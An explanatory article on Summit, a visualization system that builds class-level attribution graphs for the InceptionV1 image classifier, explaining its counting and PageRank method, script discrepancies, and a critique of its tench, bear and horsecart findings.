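# Summit: class-level attribution graphs for an image classifier

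## What Summit is and the network it explains

Summit is an interactive visualization system that shows what happens inside an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. When a user picks a class, such as "tench", a yellow-brown fish, Summit displays a graph in the browser, with rows of small synthetic pictures and lines connecting each row to the next. Each picture represents a feature that the classifier responds to strongly in photographs of that class. In the tench graph, some pictures resemble fish scales and others resemble fingers. A line means that the lower feature contributes strongly to the upper one. The rows follow the order in which the network computes, with the earliest at the bottom, so the features progress up the graph from simple textures to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

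Fred Hohman, Haekyu Park, Caleb Robinson and Duen Horng (Polo) Chau built Summit at Georgia Tech. They posted their paper online in April 2019 and presented the system that October at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference, in Vancouver. The journal version, *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2020), appeared in the January 2020 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*. The code is open source, and the demonstration covers all 1,000 classes of a well-known image classifier.

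### Filters and channels

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel. It transforms this grid in a series of layers, most of which have convolution as their basic operation. In convolution, a small window of weights, called a filter, slides across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies every number under the window by the corresponding weight and adds up the products.

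A simple filter for black-and-white pictures is a three-by-three grid of weights, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. At each position in the picture, the brightness of each pixel under the grid is multiplied by the matching weight, and the results are added. The sum is 0 over a patch of even brightness and 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, and it gives the same result wherever in the picture that edge lies.

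The sums for all positions form a new grid, the activation map, with high values where the edge occurs. The network then replaces every negative value with 0, including the −3 from the opposite edge, which is bright on the left and dark on the right. A filter together with its map is a *channel*, and the strength of its response at a position is its *activation*. Summit often calls a whole channel a "neuron", while other researchers use that word only for a single position in the map.

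A layer runs many channels side by side, and the next layer takes the whole stack of their maps as its input. Each filter in that next layer has a separate slice of weights for every incoming map. The network convolves each map with its own slice and adds up the results. Write Xᵢ for the i-th incoming map, Kᵢⱼ for the slice of filter j that applies to it, and ∗ for convolution. The output map of channel j, before the negative values drop out, is then (leaving aside a constant)

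Yⱼ = X₁ ∗ K₁ⱼ + X₂ ∗ K₂ⱼ + … + Xₙ ∗ Kₙⱼ

Each term in this sum is the contribution of one earlier channel to one later channel. A line in one of Summit's graphs represents a term that is often large. Training sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, people have to find out afterwards what a given channel responds to.

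### InceptionV1

The classifier in Summit's demonstration is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as an entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Competitors had about 1.2 million labelled images for training.

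Designers of convolutional networks normally choose one filter size for each layer. Szegedy and colleagues instead ran several sizes in parallel. Their Inception module applies filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 cells to the same input, while a fourth branch starts by pooling, which takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods. The module then stacks all the resulting maps, or channels. In the first module, the four branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of 256. Because large filters over hundreds of channels require a lot of computation, additional 1×1 filters reduce the number of channels before the larger filters run.

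InceptionV1 has a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine inception modules. The output of each module is called a *mixed layer*, and each mixed layer corresponds to one row of a Summit graph.

| Mixed layer | Positions in each map | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
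| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

Toward the output, the maps get coarser and the number of channels per layer grows, for a total of 5,488 channels across the layers. After mixed5b, the network averages each of the 1,024 maps to a single number, and a last layer converts these numbers into 1,000 class probabilities.

The usual score for such a network is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Hohman and colleagues give 89.5% for InceptionV1, which fits the top-5 error of 10.07% that Szegedy and colleagues originally reported for a single network given one crop of each image. Their winning entry reduced the error to 6.67% by averaging seven networks over 144 crops per image.

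InceptionV1, a 2014 network with about 6.8 million weights, is tiny and very old by the standards of 2026, but it has remained in use for research. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability (2018)*, an interactive article from the online journal Distill, used it because "its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful", and noted that the reason was still under investigation. Later researchers used the same network to trace circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights between them. Sharing a network makes results easy to compare. But InceptionV1 is a favourable test, so a method that produces readable pictures on it may do worse on a network whose channels make less sense to people.

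### Pictures of channels

Summit uses *feature visualization* to show what a channel responds to, since a reader can't tell this from a name like "channel 409 of mixed4b". It follows the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed on the same network in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Training adjusts a network's weights using a fixed set of images, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen channel, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the channel's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated the calculation and adjustment 2,560 times for most of their images.

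Without a constraint, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the channel but never occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalize fine detail, though this also blurs real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the channel after these changes can build up. Summit combines random changes of this sort (shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees) with a mathematical description of the image in which fine detail builds up less readily.

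An image built up from noise contains only what raises the channel's activation, whereas a real ImageNet photograph that excites the channel may also contain other things. If the photographs that most excite a channel all show a dog on grass, we can't tell from them whether it responds to the dog or to the grass.

But a synthetic image can mislead too, because it tends to show one extreme case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a channel in mixed4a whose synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then generated several images at once, optimizing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Real image patches supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another channel, in mixed4e, responds to cats, foxes and cars, so no single label describes it.

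Real patches like these, chosen because the channel responds to them very strongly, are called *dataset examples*. Summit shows the synthetic picture in the graph, and adds ten dataset examples when the user points at it. Viewed through these images, the layers of InceptionV1 form a rough progression. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the same work, describes it as running from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. Later research has made it more important to ask how far the synthetic pictures can be trusted.

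### The gap between one image and a whole class

By 2019, researchers could visualize every channel of InceptionV1 and explain individual decisions. *Summit* (Park, Hohman and colleagues, 2019), the slides for the Vancouver talk, begins with a network that wrongly labels an image "truck" and two existing kinds of heat map that mark the parts of the image responsible for the label. Each map covers only one photograph, so someone who wants to know how the network represents trucks in general would have to look through over a thousand maps and somehow keep a tally.

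Summit grew out of an earlier survey of visualization tools for deep learning, according to Hohman's doctoral dissertation, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2020). The survey had found that most work explained single images or single neurons, and that higher-level explanations were scarce. Summit was meant to provide one by summarizing, for each class, which channels matter across all the images in that class and how those channels feed one another. Several existing tools already did part of this.

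*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came close for a single photograph. Its interfaces show which channels respond to, say, a Labrador retriever, and how much a "floppy ear" channel adds to the final answer. Clicking on a channel brings up the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it. Contributions are estimated by multiplying a channel's activation by the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. To keep the display small, the article also merges channels and positions into a handful of groups, but every new image needs its own set. The authors had a formula for making the groups in successive layers fit together, and said they would not be surprised if something better replaced it.

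The activation atlas, a technique from 2019, has the opposite strengths. To build it, researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They arranged these records on a plane with similar ones close together, averaged the records within each cell of a grid, and drew a feature visualization for every average. The result is a map of a whole layer, with regions such as those for animal heads, lettering, and fruit. A user can restrict the map to a single class. For the class "sandbar", for example, sand and water contribute separately in mixed4c but have fused in mixed5b. Each layer has its own map, and no lines connect the maps, so the reader has to guess how a region of one gives rise to a region of the next.

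The atlas went further than Summit in one respect, because its makers used it to predict mistakes and then provoked them. One region that counted toward "great white shark" looked like the stitching on a baseball, so they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to great white shark. Across several such pairs of classes, similar patches changed the answer to the intended one in about two out of five images. Such an experiment tests whether a feature affects the network's answer, which a picture of the feature cannot establish.

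The idea of drawing a network as a graph came from visual analytics, the branch of visualization research that Summit belongs to. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presented CNNVis, which groups channels with similar behaviour into clusters and draws the connections between clusters, with positive weights in green and negative ones in red. It was meant to help engineers repair networks. In one case, a training run had stalled, and the display turned almost entirely red because nearly all the weights had become negative. As a result, most activations were 0 and the network could not learn. The engineer added a step that rescales the values between layers, and the network then trained to an error of 9.43%.

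CNNVis ran on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. A user could highlight the channels that respond to a chosen class, but the connections were the same for every class because they showed only the weights. A Summit graph draws only the connections that carry strong signals for the chosen class. However, it drops CNNVis's distinction between green and red connections, so a reader cannot see which channels suppress which.

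*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, the system most similar to Summit. It was built to study adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to make a network fail. AEVis extracts a "datapath", the channels and connections responsible for a prediction, and compares the path of a normal panda photograph with that of an altered one that the network classifies as a monkey. An expert who advised on the design made much the same complaint that appears in the Summit paper: the path for one image may not represent the class, since a close-up of a panda's face will not involve the channel for a panda's body. AEVis can therefore compute a common path for a set of images. Each set in the panda study had 11 images, whereas a typical ImageNet class has a thousand or more. The display sorts the channels within each layer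 into boxes according to which datapaths they belong to, and it draws connections between whole layers rather than between individual channels.

Hohman calls Summit's graph the first scalable graph representation of what a deep network has learned. CNNVis and AEVis had already represented networks as graphs, so the claim depends on the word "scalable". Summit built graphs for every class of ImageNet, using all its training images, whereas AEVis had built them for a few handpicked groups.

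AEVis was more careful, though, about which channels deserve a place in the graph. It looks for the smallest set S of channels that preserves the network's prediction, by minimizing

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(x) is the prediction for image x, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the channels in S are active, |S| is the size of the set, and λ sets how heavily a larger set is penalized. An exact solution would take far too long, so AEVis approximates it, using the same product of activation and rate of change as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Its designers rejected the simpler method of keeping the most active channels because of cases like a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball. The most active channel responded to the ball, which has no bearing on whether the animal is a sheepdog, and the channel for the dog's head came second. Summit does start from the most active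 channels. Counting over a whole class gives it some protection, since most sheepdog photographs don't include a ball, but not when an irrelevant object appears in most of the class's photographs.

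## Computing the attribution graph of a class

To build the graph of a class, Summit counts how often each channel is among the most active in its layer across the class's photographs, and how often each connection is among the strongest into its target channel. It combines the two sets of counts using PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and uses the resulting scores to choose which channels to display. The photographs come from ImageNet's training set, which has an average of about 1,281 per class. Summit groups the photographs by their ImageNet labels, so a tench photograph that the network mistakes for another fish still counts toward the tench graph.

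### Counting the most active channels

A channel's map in mixed4b has 14 × 14 = 196 activations, and Summit keeps only the largest. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because an average can hide relevant channels. For example, a channel for dog ears might reach 10 at the one position where a photograph shows an ear and stay at 0 everywhere else. Its average is only 0.05, a tenth of the average for a channel with a faint response of 0.5 at every position. However, the maximum doesn't distinguish a feature that appears once from one that fills the picture.

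Each photograph now has one number per channel, and Summit needs a rule for which of these numbers count as high. The simplest rule (Method 1 in the paper) takes a fixed number of top channels from each photograph. Consider a layer with four channels and a class with three photographs:

| Photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
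| C | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the top two channels in each photograph get a point, the totals are 2, 3, 1 and 0. Channel 3's activation of 1.5 in photograph C counts for one point, the same as channel 1's activation of 6 in photograph A. Hohman and colleagues object to using a fixed number of channels because it includes weak channels when one channel dominates a photograph, and leaves out most of the active channels when many are about equally active.

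Summit therefore uses a rule based on shares (Method 2). It divides each activation by the total for its photograph, which turns row A into 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Starting with the most active channel, it gives each channel a point until the running total of the shares exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, only channel 1 gets a point for photograph A, and only channel 2 gets one for photograph C. Both channels get a point for photograph B, because channel 1 has just 35% of the total there. The final counts for the four channels are 2, 2, 0 and 0.

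That is the rule as the authors describe it in words, but their formula is different. It awards points to the largest number m of channels for which

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ ≤ τ

where z₁ is the largest share in the photograph, z₂ the next largest, and so on, and τ is the threshold. Under this formula, the channel that crosses the threshold gets no point. Photographs A and C then contribute nothing, and the counts are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The verbal rule makes more sense, since the formula throws out exactly those photographs in which one channel stands out most. (The formula for the shares has a slip too: it divides by a channel's sum over all photographs, although the text describes a sum over all channels in one photograph.) To find out which rule produced the published graphs, a reader would have to check *activation-matrices.ipynb*, the notebook that Hohman's guide to the code lists for this step.

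Summit's actual threshold is 3%. It is small because the activations often follow a power law, with a few very high values and a long tail of low ones. The threshold also limits how many channels can score. The most active 3% of a layer's channels together have at least 3% of its activation, so only about 3% of the channels can score before the threshold is reached. By the verbal rule, a photograph can give points to at most 8 of the 256 channels in mixed3a and 31 of the 1,024 in mixed5b. If one channel alone has more than 3%, it is the only one to score.

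This method compares the activations of different channels directly, as if they were on the same scale. A channel with high values in nearly every photograph will therefore have a high count for nearly every class, and Summit doesn't correct for a channel's counts in other classes. The counts measure how common a channel is in a class, which can be very different from how well it distinguishes that class from others.

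### Counting the strongest connections

The activation counts treat each layer separately, so they can't show how the channels of one layer build on those of the layer before. In a dense layer, where each unit has a single number instead of a map, this is easy to calculate: an earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. In a convolutional layer, the contribution of channel i to channel j is a whole map, the term Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ in the sum that makes up channel j. Summit reduces the map to its largest value, which it uses as the *influence* of the connection:

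Lᵢⱼ = max (Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ)

Hohman and colleagues considered summing the map instead, or taking its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. They chose the maximum because they think classification depends on how strongly a "dog ear" appears, whereas a sum might reflect how many places it appears in.

For each photograph and each target channel, Summit then gives one point to each of the five earlier channels with the greatest influence. It returns to a fixed number here because the influence values followed a power law less often than the activations did.

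The script for this step, *influence.py*, departs from the formula by calculating each map only at every third position in each direction, presumably to save time. On a 14 × 14 map, it covers 25 of the 196 positions, so it can miss the peak.

A more serious problem is that the maximum favours positive contributions, so Summit tends to miss channels that inhibit the target by lowering its activation. Suppose that three earlier channels contribute 2, −6 and 1.5 to a target at some position, and that these are also the maxima of their maps. They add up to −2.5, which the network replaces with 0, so the target does not activate there. Summit still ranks the channel that contributed 2 first and the channel that contributed −6 last, even though the −6 kept the target from activating. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, the inhibiting channel would have almost no chance of reaching the top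 five.

For a 1×1 filter with a negative weight, the score does not reflect the strength of the inhibition if the earlier channel has zero activation somewhere in the photograph. The contribution is 0 at those positions and negative everywhere else, so its maximum is 0 whether the weight is −0.1 or −10.

The Frobenius norm would have avoided this, because squaring removes the minus sign. The script still contains a disabled line that uses the norm, as well as an older version that sets negative values to 0 and sums the rest. With the norm, the inhibiting channel in the example would rank first. But the graph would also need to show the sign, since otherwise a line could mean either support or suppression.

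The script also awards five points per photograph for every target channel, including channels that don't respond to the photograph. Over 1,281 photographs, each target accounts for about 6,400 points, even if it is unrelated to the class. When the target does respond, it may do so in one corner of the picture while the earlier channel makes its largest contribution in another. So a high count means that a connection often carries a large positive signal compared with the target's other connections, but that signal may not have helped to activate the target.

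#### Paths through a module

Many connections between mixed layers have two steps, because they pass through the channels that a module's 1×1 filters produce for its larger filters. For example, a channel in mixed4a can reach a 3×3 channel in mixed4b only through one of these inner channels. Summit counts the two steps separately and merges them by taking the smaller count.

Suppose a class has 1,300 photographs, and the step into an inner channel scores in 900 of them and the step out of it in 400. The merged connection gets a weight of 400, the largest number of photographs in which both steps can have scored. This is probably what Hohman and colleagues mean by calling the merged weights "maximal". But the 400 photographs could be exactly those in which the first step didn't score, and then the graph would contain a path that didn't score as a whole in any photograph. Summit doesn't explain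 what happens when several inner channels join the same two outer ones.

Hohman and colleagues report that they repeated both counts without five uninformative channels, but an error in the published script applies the exclusions to the wrong layer. When the script ranks the channels of mixed3a by their influence on mixed3b, it skips numbers 390, 399 and 412, which are the uninformative channels of mixed3b. Mixed3a has only 256 channels, so the script skips nothing, and the uninformative channels of mixed3a (67 and 190) can still take places in the top five. Deleting them from the graph afterwards would not give those places to other channels.

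### Choosing channels with Personalized PageRank

Summit now has a large graph for each class, with a few thousand channels as vertices and a few hundred thousand weighted connections as edges. It uses Personalized PageRank to reduce this graph to a readable size. Google developed the original PageRank to judge the importance of web pages from the links between them. The mathematics works for any graph (Gleich, 2014, *PageRank Beyond the Web*), and researchers have applied it to subjects as varied as road networks and neuroscience.

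Imagine someone walking at random from vertex to vertex, choosing heavier edges more often. Every so often, the walker jumps back to a starting vertex, and in the personalized version some vertices are more likely starting points than others. A vertex's score is the probability of finding the walker there in the long run, according to igraph's *Personalized PageRank on a grid*, a tutorial for a graph-analysis library. For channel j, the score is

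sⱼ = (1 − α) vⱼ + α (s₁w₁ⱼ/W₁ + s₂w₂ⱼ/W₂ + … + sₙwₙⱼ/Wₙ)

Here α is the probability that the walker continues along an edge instead of restarting, and vⱼ is the probability that a restart leads to channel j. The weight of the edge from channel i to channel j is wᵢⱼ, and Wᵢ is the total weight of the edges leaving channel i. Each score depends on the others, so Summit starts with a guess and applies the formula for 100 iterations.

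In Summit, the activation counts determine where the walker restarts, and the influence counts determine where it goes next. A channel can therefore score highly if it is often among the most active, has strong connections to other high-scoring channels, or both. Before the walk, Summit divides each layer's activation counts by the highest count in that layer, so the restart values range from 0 to 1 in every layer.

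Hohman and colleagues don't state the value of α or the direction of the edges. They ran 100 iterations, which is the default maximum in NetworkX, the Python library they used, so they may well have kept its default α of 0.85. In that case, the walker restarts with a probability of 15% at each step.

The direction matters because a walker that can only move up the network favours channels that receive strong influences, while one that can only move down favours channels that exert them. The paper's reason for rescaling the activation counts suggests that the walker can move both ways. According to Summit, mixed3a and mixed5b would otherwise score too low because each has only one neighbouring layer. This makes sense if the walker can enter the middle layers from above and below. If all the edges pointed upward, mixed5b would have an incoming layer like any other and no such disadvantage.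 The notebook *attribution-graph.ipynb* builds the graphs, so both points can be checked there.

A small example shows what PageRank adds to the activation counts. Suppose two lower channels, a and b, both connect to an upper channel, c, and all three are equally likely starting points. The edge between a and c has a weight of 300, and the edge between b and c has a weight of 100. If the walker can move in both directions and α is 0.85, the scores are 0.36 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.49 for c. The activation counts alone would rank a and b equally.

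But the example also shows how errors in the influence counts can spread. If c never responds to the class's photographs, its restart value is 0, but it keeps all its weighted connections, so the walker can still pass through it. Channels that feed into c can then gain score from it.

Finally, Summit picks the highest-scoring channels in each layer until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. Summit uses this value because the scores, like the activations, roughly follow a power law, so a few channels score far higher than the rest. By the same argument as for the 3% threshold, a row of the graph can contain at most about 7.5% of its layer's channels, or 77 in mixed5b, and usually contains far fewer. Because the threshold applies to each layer separately, every layer gets a row, even if none of its channels is particularly important for the class.

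### The missing link to the class score

The graph ends at mixed5b, one step short of the class scores, which the network computes from the averages of that layer's maps (leaving aside a constant):

score of class c = w₁꜀ · mean(Y₁) + w₂꜀ · mean(Y₂) + … + w₁₀₂₄꜀ · mean(Y₁₀₂₄)

The weight wⱼ꜀ determines whether channel j counts for or against class c, and by how much. Summit doesn't use these weights. A channel in mixed5b that is often very active in photographs of tench can appear in the tench graph even if its weight for "tench" is 0, which makes it irrelevant to the answer, or negative, which makes it evidence against tench.

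Summit ranks maps by their maximum activation, which also fits badly with this last step. A 7 × 7 map with a single activation of 10 and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.2. A map with an activation of 2 at every position has an average of 2, so with the same weight it adds about ten times as much to the class score, but Summit ranks it below the map with the single peak.

For mixed5b, each channel's contribution to the class score would have been easy to calculate, since it is exactly the product of weight and average activation. For earlier layers, the calculation is harder because a channel's effect passes through all the layers above it. AEVis and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimated such effects from rates of change. Another option is ablation, switching off a channel and measuring how far the class score falls. Summit uses neither method. Its graphs show which channels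 are typically active and which large positive signals flow between them, so calling a channel in the graph "important" for the network's answer goes beyond what Summit calculates.

Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on the best way to compute attribution. They suggest that layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a prediction's score backwards over each layer's channels, could replace activations as the basis for their counts. This would connect the graph to the class score, a connection it currently lacks.

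### Cost, settings and other networks

The simple measures make Summit fast enough to cover all of ImageNet. Counting activations takes only one pass through the network per photograph. Computing influences takes longer because every pair of connected channels has its own map. In mixed3b, the 1×1 branch alone has 128 filters over 256 incoming channels, so each photograph produces 32,768 maps. PageRank then takes about 30 seconds per class. Hohman and colleagues processed all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a workstation with eight GPUs and 80 processor cores. A single class takes a few minutes on one GPU.

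The procedure depends on several numbers that the authors chose by inspection: 3% for activations, five connections per target and 7.5% for PageRank. They say that these settings made little difference in their tests as the number of photographs grew, but they give no figures. More photographs make the counts steadier, but they can't cancel the effect of a cut-off. If Summit kept 15% of the PageRank weight instead of 7.5%, most rows would get longer however many photographs were used.

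The method isn't specific to InceptionV1, and Hohman and colleagues expect it to transfer easily to VGG, an older and simpler design. ResNets need a small change because their skip connections carry a layer's output past some of the following layers and add it back in later. Hohman and colleagues propose treating these connections as additional edges, but they didn't test this. They also suggest applying Summit to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Summit could draw a graph for each network but not for the interaction between them.

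Anyone trying this will have to update the code first. Ecosyste.ms' *Summit Notebooks*, a catalogue entry for the repository, dates the last change to 3 October 2019 and lists five open issues. The influence script uses TensorFlow 1 commands that no longer work in the same form in TensorFlow 2, and it reads the photographs from a folder on one of the authors' machines. It also prepares them with a function written for InceptionV3, a later network, so the pixel values may need checking against the range that InceptionV1 expects. The script lists 508 channels for mixed4a, four fewer than in the original design, which matters when matching channel numbers with another copy of the network. The public demonstration avoids these problems because it displays graphs that the authors computed in advance.

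## Reading a graph and judging the authors' findings

Summit shows three linked views on one page: a map of all the classes, a list of the classes, and the attribution graph of the class the user has selected.

### The three views

The map has one dot per class. Summit already has a count for every channel in a layer, so in mixed4d each class is represented by a list of 528 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP places these lists on a plane so that similar ones tend to be close together. The user can switch layers with a small diagram of the network above the map, and the dots move to their new positions. Summit starts each layer's map from the previous one, which makes the movements easier to compare.

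Below the map, the list ranks the classes by their similarity to the selected one. Summit uses cosine similarity, which for two classes with channel counts a₁ … aₙ and b₁ … bₙ is

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) · √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the two classes' counts are in the same proportions, and 0 if no channel has a nonzero count in both. Each entry in the list also shows the network's accuracy on that class and a small histogram of its predicted probabilities. A user looking for weaknesses can sort by accuracy and start with the worst classes.

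In the graph, the size of a picture shows how many photographs had that channel among their most active, and the thickness of a line shows the influence count. When the user points at a picture, Summit highlights its lines and shows the ten real patches. Moving the pointer sideways across the picture reveals four more synthetic images, which the program optimized to differ from one another. If the graph is too crowded, the user can move a slider to remove the channels with the lowest activation counts.

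The user can't tell from a picture's size why its channel is in the graph. PageRank may have selected a channel with a small picture because the channel has strong connections, and the slider will remove that channel early.

Differences in row length are also hard to interpret. Hohman and colleagues point out that "strawberry" has only a few large pictures in mixed5a, which they take to mean that the layer already has specific detectors for strawberries. "Drum" has many smaller ones, so they think recognizing a drum takes several detectors working together. But drum photographs may be more varied, which would spread the counts over more channels. The authors also observe that the early layers have very few important channels, but this is partly because the 7.5% cut-off allows at most about 19 pictures in mixed3a, far fewer than in mixed5b.

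### Tench and lionfish

The paper's main example is tench. Going up the graph from mixed3a, Hohman and colleagues found no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, and these responded only to the fish's body, not to its eyes, face or fins. Many of the real patches showed fingers holding a fish. When the authors checked the training photographs, they found that most showed a person holding the fish. Park and colleagues drew the lesson on a slide that data is important too.

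The photographs explain why the hand channels are in the graph. Hohman and colleagues make the stronger claim that the prediction "is dependent on" a channel for hands holding fish, but activation counts can't establish that dependence.

Independent support comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built BagNets, networks that look at small patches of a photograph separately and average the evidence:

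score of class c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₚ) / P

Here P is the number of patches, e₁ is the evidence for class c in the first patch, and so on. The formula gives the exact contribution of every patch. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, not far below InceptionV1. Its strongest evidence for tench often came from fingers in front of a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge looked into this and found that people in the photographs typically hold the fish up like a trophy.

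So at least one network trained on ImageNet treats fingers as evidence for tench. InceptionV1 may rely on them less, because it can combine information from the whole picture, whereas a BagNet processes each small patch separately. Brendel and Bethge also covered the patches that mattered most to a BagNet and found that four standard networks became less confident in their answers. This suggests that different networks use similar parts of a photograph, but InceptionV1 was not among the four. Hohman and colleagues did not try the direct test, which would be to paint over the hands in tench photographs and measure how far InceptionV1's score for tench falls.

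Instead, they compared tench with lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. The lionfish graph had no channels for people and few for parts of fish, but many for textures such as stripes and quills. A very active channel for orange fish in water appeared only in the final layers.

The comparison shows that person channels don't appear in every fish graph. It can't show whether the network uses them to identify tench, because a class whose photographs contain no people would have no person channels either way. The lionfish result may also have a simpler explanation. Lionfish are covered in stripes and spines, so their photographs will strongly activate texture channels whether or not those channels determine the classification.

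### Horsecarts, bears and zebras

Some classes moved a long way on the map from one layer to the next. "Horsecart" started near machines (harvester, thresher and snowplow), moved to animals (bison, wild boar and ox) in the middle layers, and returned to the machines at the end. To find out why, Hohman and colleagues opened its graph and found channels for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, in higher layers, horses with saddles and gear. They suggest using classes like this to test whether the network treats some classes as combinations of others.

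But every horsecart photograph contains both an animal and a machine. The position of "horsecart" in a layer may therefore depend on how many of that layer's channels respond to animals and how many to machines, even if the network doesn't treat the class any differently. UMAP could also affect the position, because it can't preserve all the distances when it reduces hundreds of numbers to two. The paper doesn't specify whether the neighbours come from the map or from the full counts, which would be safer to use.

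The authors compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears by looking for shared channels. Summit displays only one graph at a time, and they left a comparison tool for future work. The two classes shared many channels in mixed4c, but in higher layers they had separate channels for black fur, brown fur and each bear's face. Hohman and colleagues conclude that InceptionV1 appears to tell the two apart by colour, much as a person might, though they caution that this is only one example.

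The cut-off complicates such comparisons. A channel that just makes it into the black bear graph and just misses the brown bear graph will look like a difference between the classes, although its scores for the two are nearly the same. Even a real difference in fur channels shows only that the photographs differ in colour and that the network detects it. To test whether colour determines the label, someone could recolour photographs of black bears and count how many the network then labels as brown bears.

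The zebra and green mamba (a snake) classes have only a few important channels in the middle layers. This led Hohman and colleagues to propose a new classifier, which they didn't build. It would find the most active channels for each class in all the layers, take the maximum of each channel's map, and feed these numbers into a single dense layer that makes the decision.

The authors offer another explanation for the pattern. During training, InceptionV1 has extra outputs attached to its middle layers, which may push those layers to recognize some classes early. Training the proposed classifier would have shown whether the selected channels can tell the classes apart, such as zebras from other striped things.

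### Five channels that fire for every class

While exploring the graphs, Hohman and colleagues noticed that some channels kept appearing regardless of the class. Channel 67 of mixed3a, for instance, responds to the frame of the image, which every photograph has. They found five such channels: 67 and 190 in mixed3a, and 390, 399 and 412 in mixed3b. They confirmed the pattern by hand for more than 100 classes and by computation for all of them, then regenerated all the graphs without these channels.

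The problem comes from counting within one class at a time. Suppose the frame channel is among the most active in 95% of tench photographs and 95% of all photographs, while a hand channel is among the most active in 60% of tench photographs and 6% of all photographs. Summit ranks the frame channel higher because 95 is more than 60. Dividing by the overall rate would reverse the order:

share of the class's photographs ÷ share of all photographs

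The frame channel now gets 1, so it gives no information about tench, and the hand channel gets 10. Using the maximum activation makes the problem worse, because a channel can score from a strong response at the edge of the picture, whatever is in the middle.

Removing five channels by hand handles only the extreme cases. A channel that fires for half of all classes stays in and can appear in hundreds of graphs as though it were typical of each class. Such channels also inflate the similarities in the class list. If two classes each have a count of 1,000 for the same general channel and 500 for a channel of their own, their cosine similarity is 0.8, but it would be 0 without the general channel. The division would catch these cases automatically, but it would need a minimum count so that a very rare channel couldn't get a high ratio from a handful of photographs.

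Hohman and colleagues call the five channels "non-semantic" and acknowledge that Summit has no automatic way to measure whether a channel is meaningful. A channel that means nothing to people may still be useful to the network, for example by marking where the picture ends. Removing such a channel makes the graph easier to read but may not make it more faithful to the computation.

### How well people can read the pictures

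The authors chose names such as "quills" and "hands holding fish" by looking at each channel's images and deciding what they showed. Since 2020, several experiments have tested how much people learn from such images.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used InceptionV1 and the same visualization method as Summit. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the images they had been shown were synthetic and 92% when they were real photographs. In the second, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than lay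 people.

In one condition, participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is closer to what a Summit graph shows. They answered correctly about 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. This suggests that Summit emphasizes the wrong images, because it always displays the synthetic one and shows the real patches, which are probably more informative, only when the user points at it.

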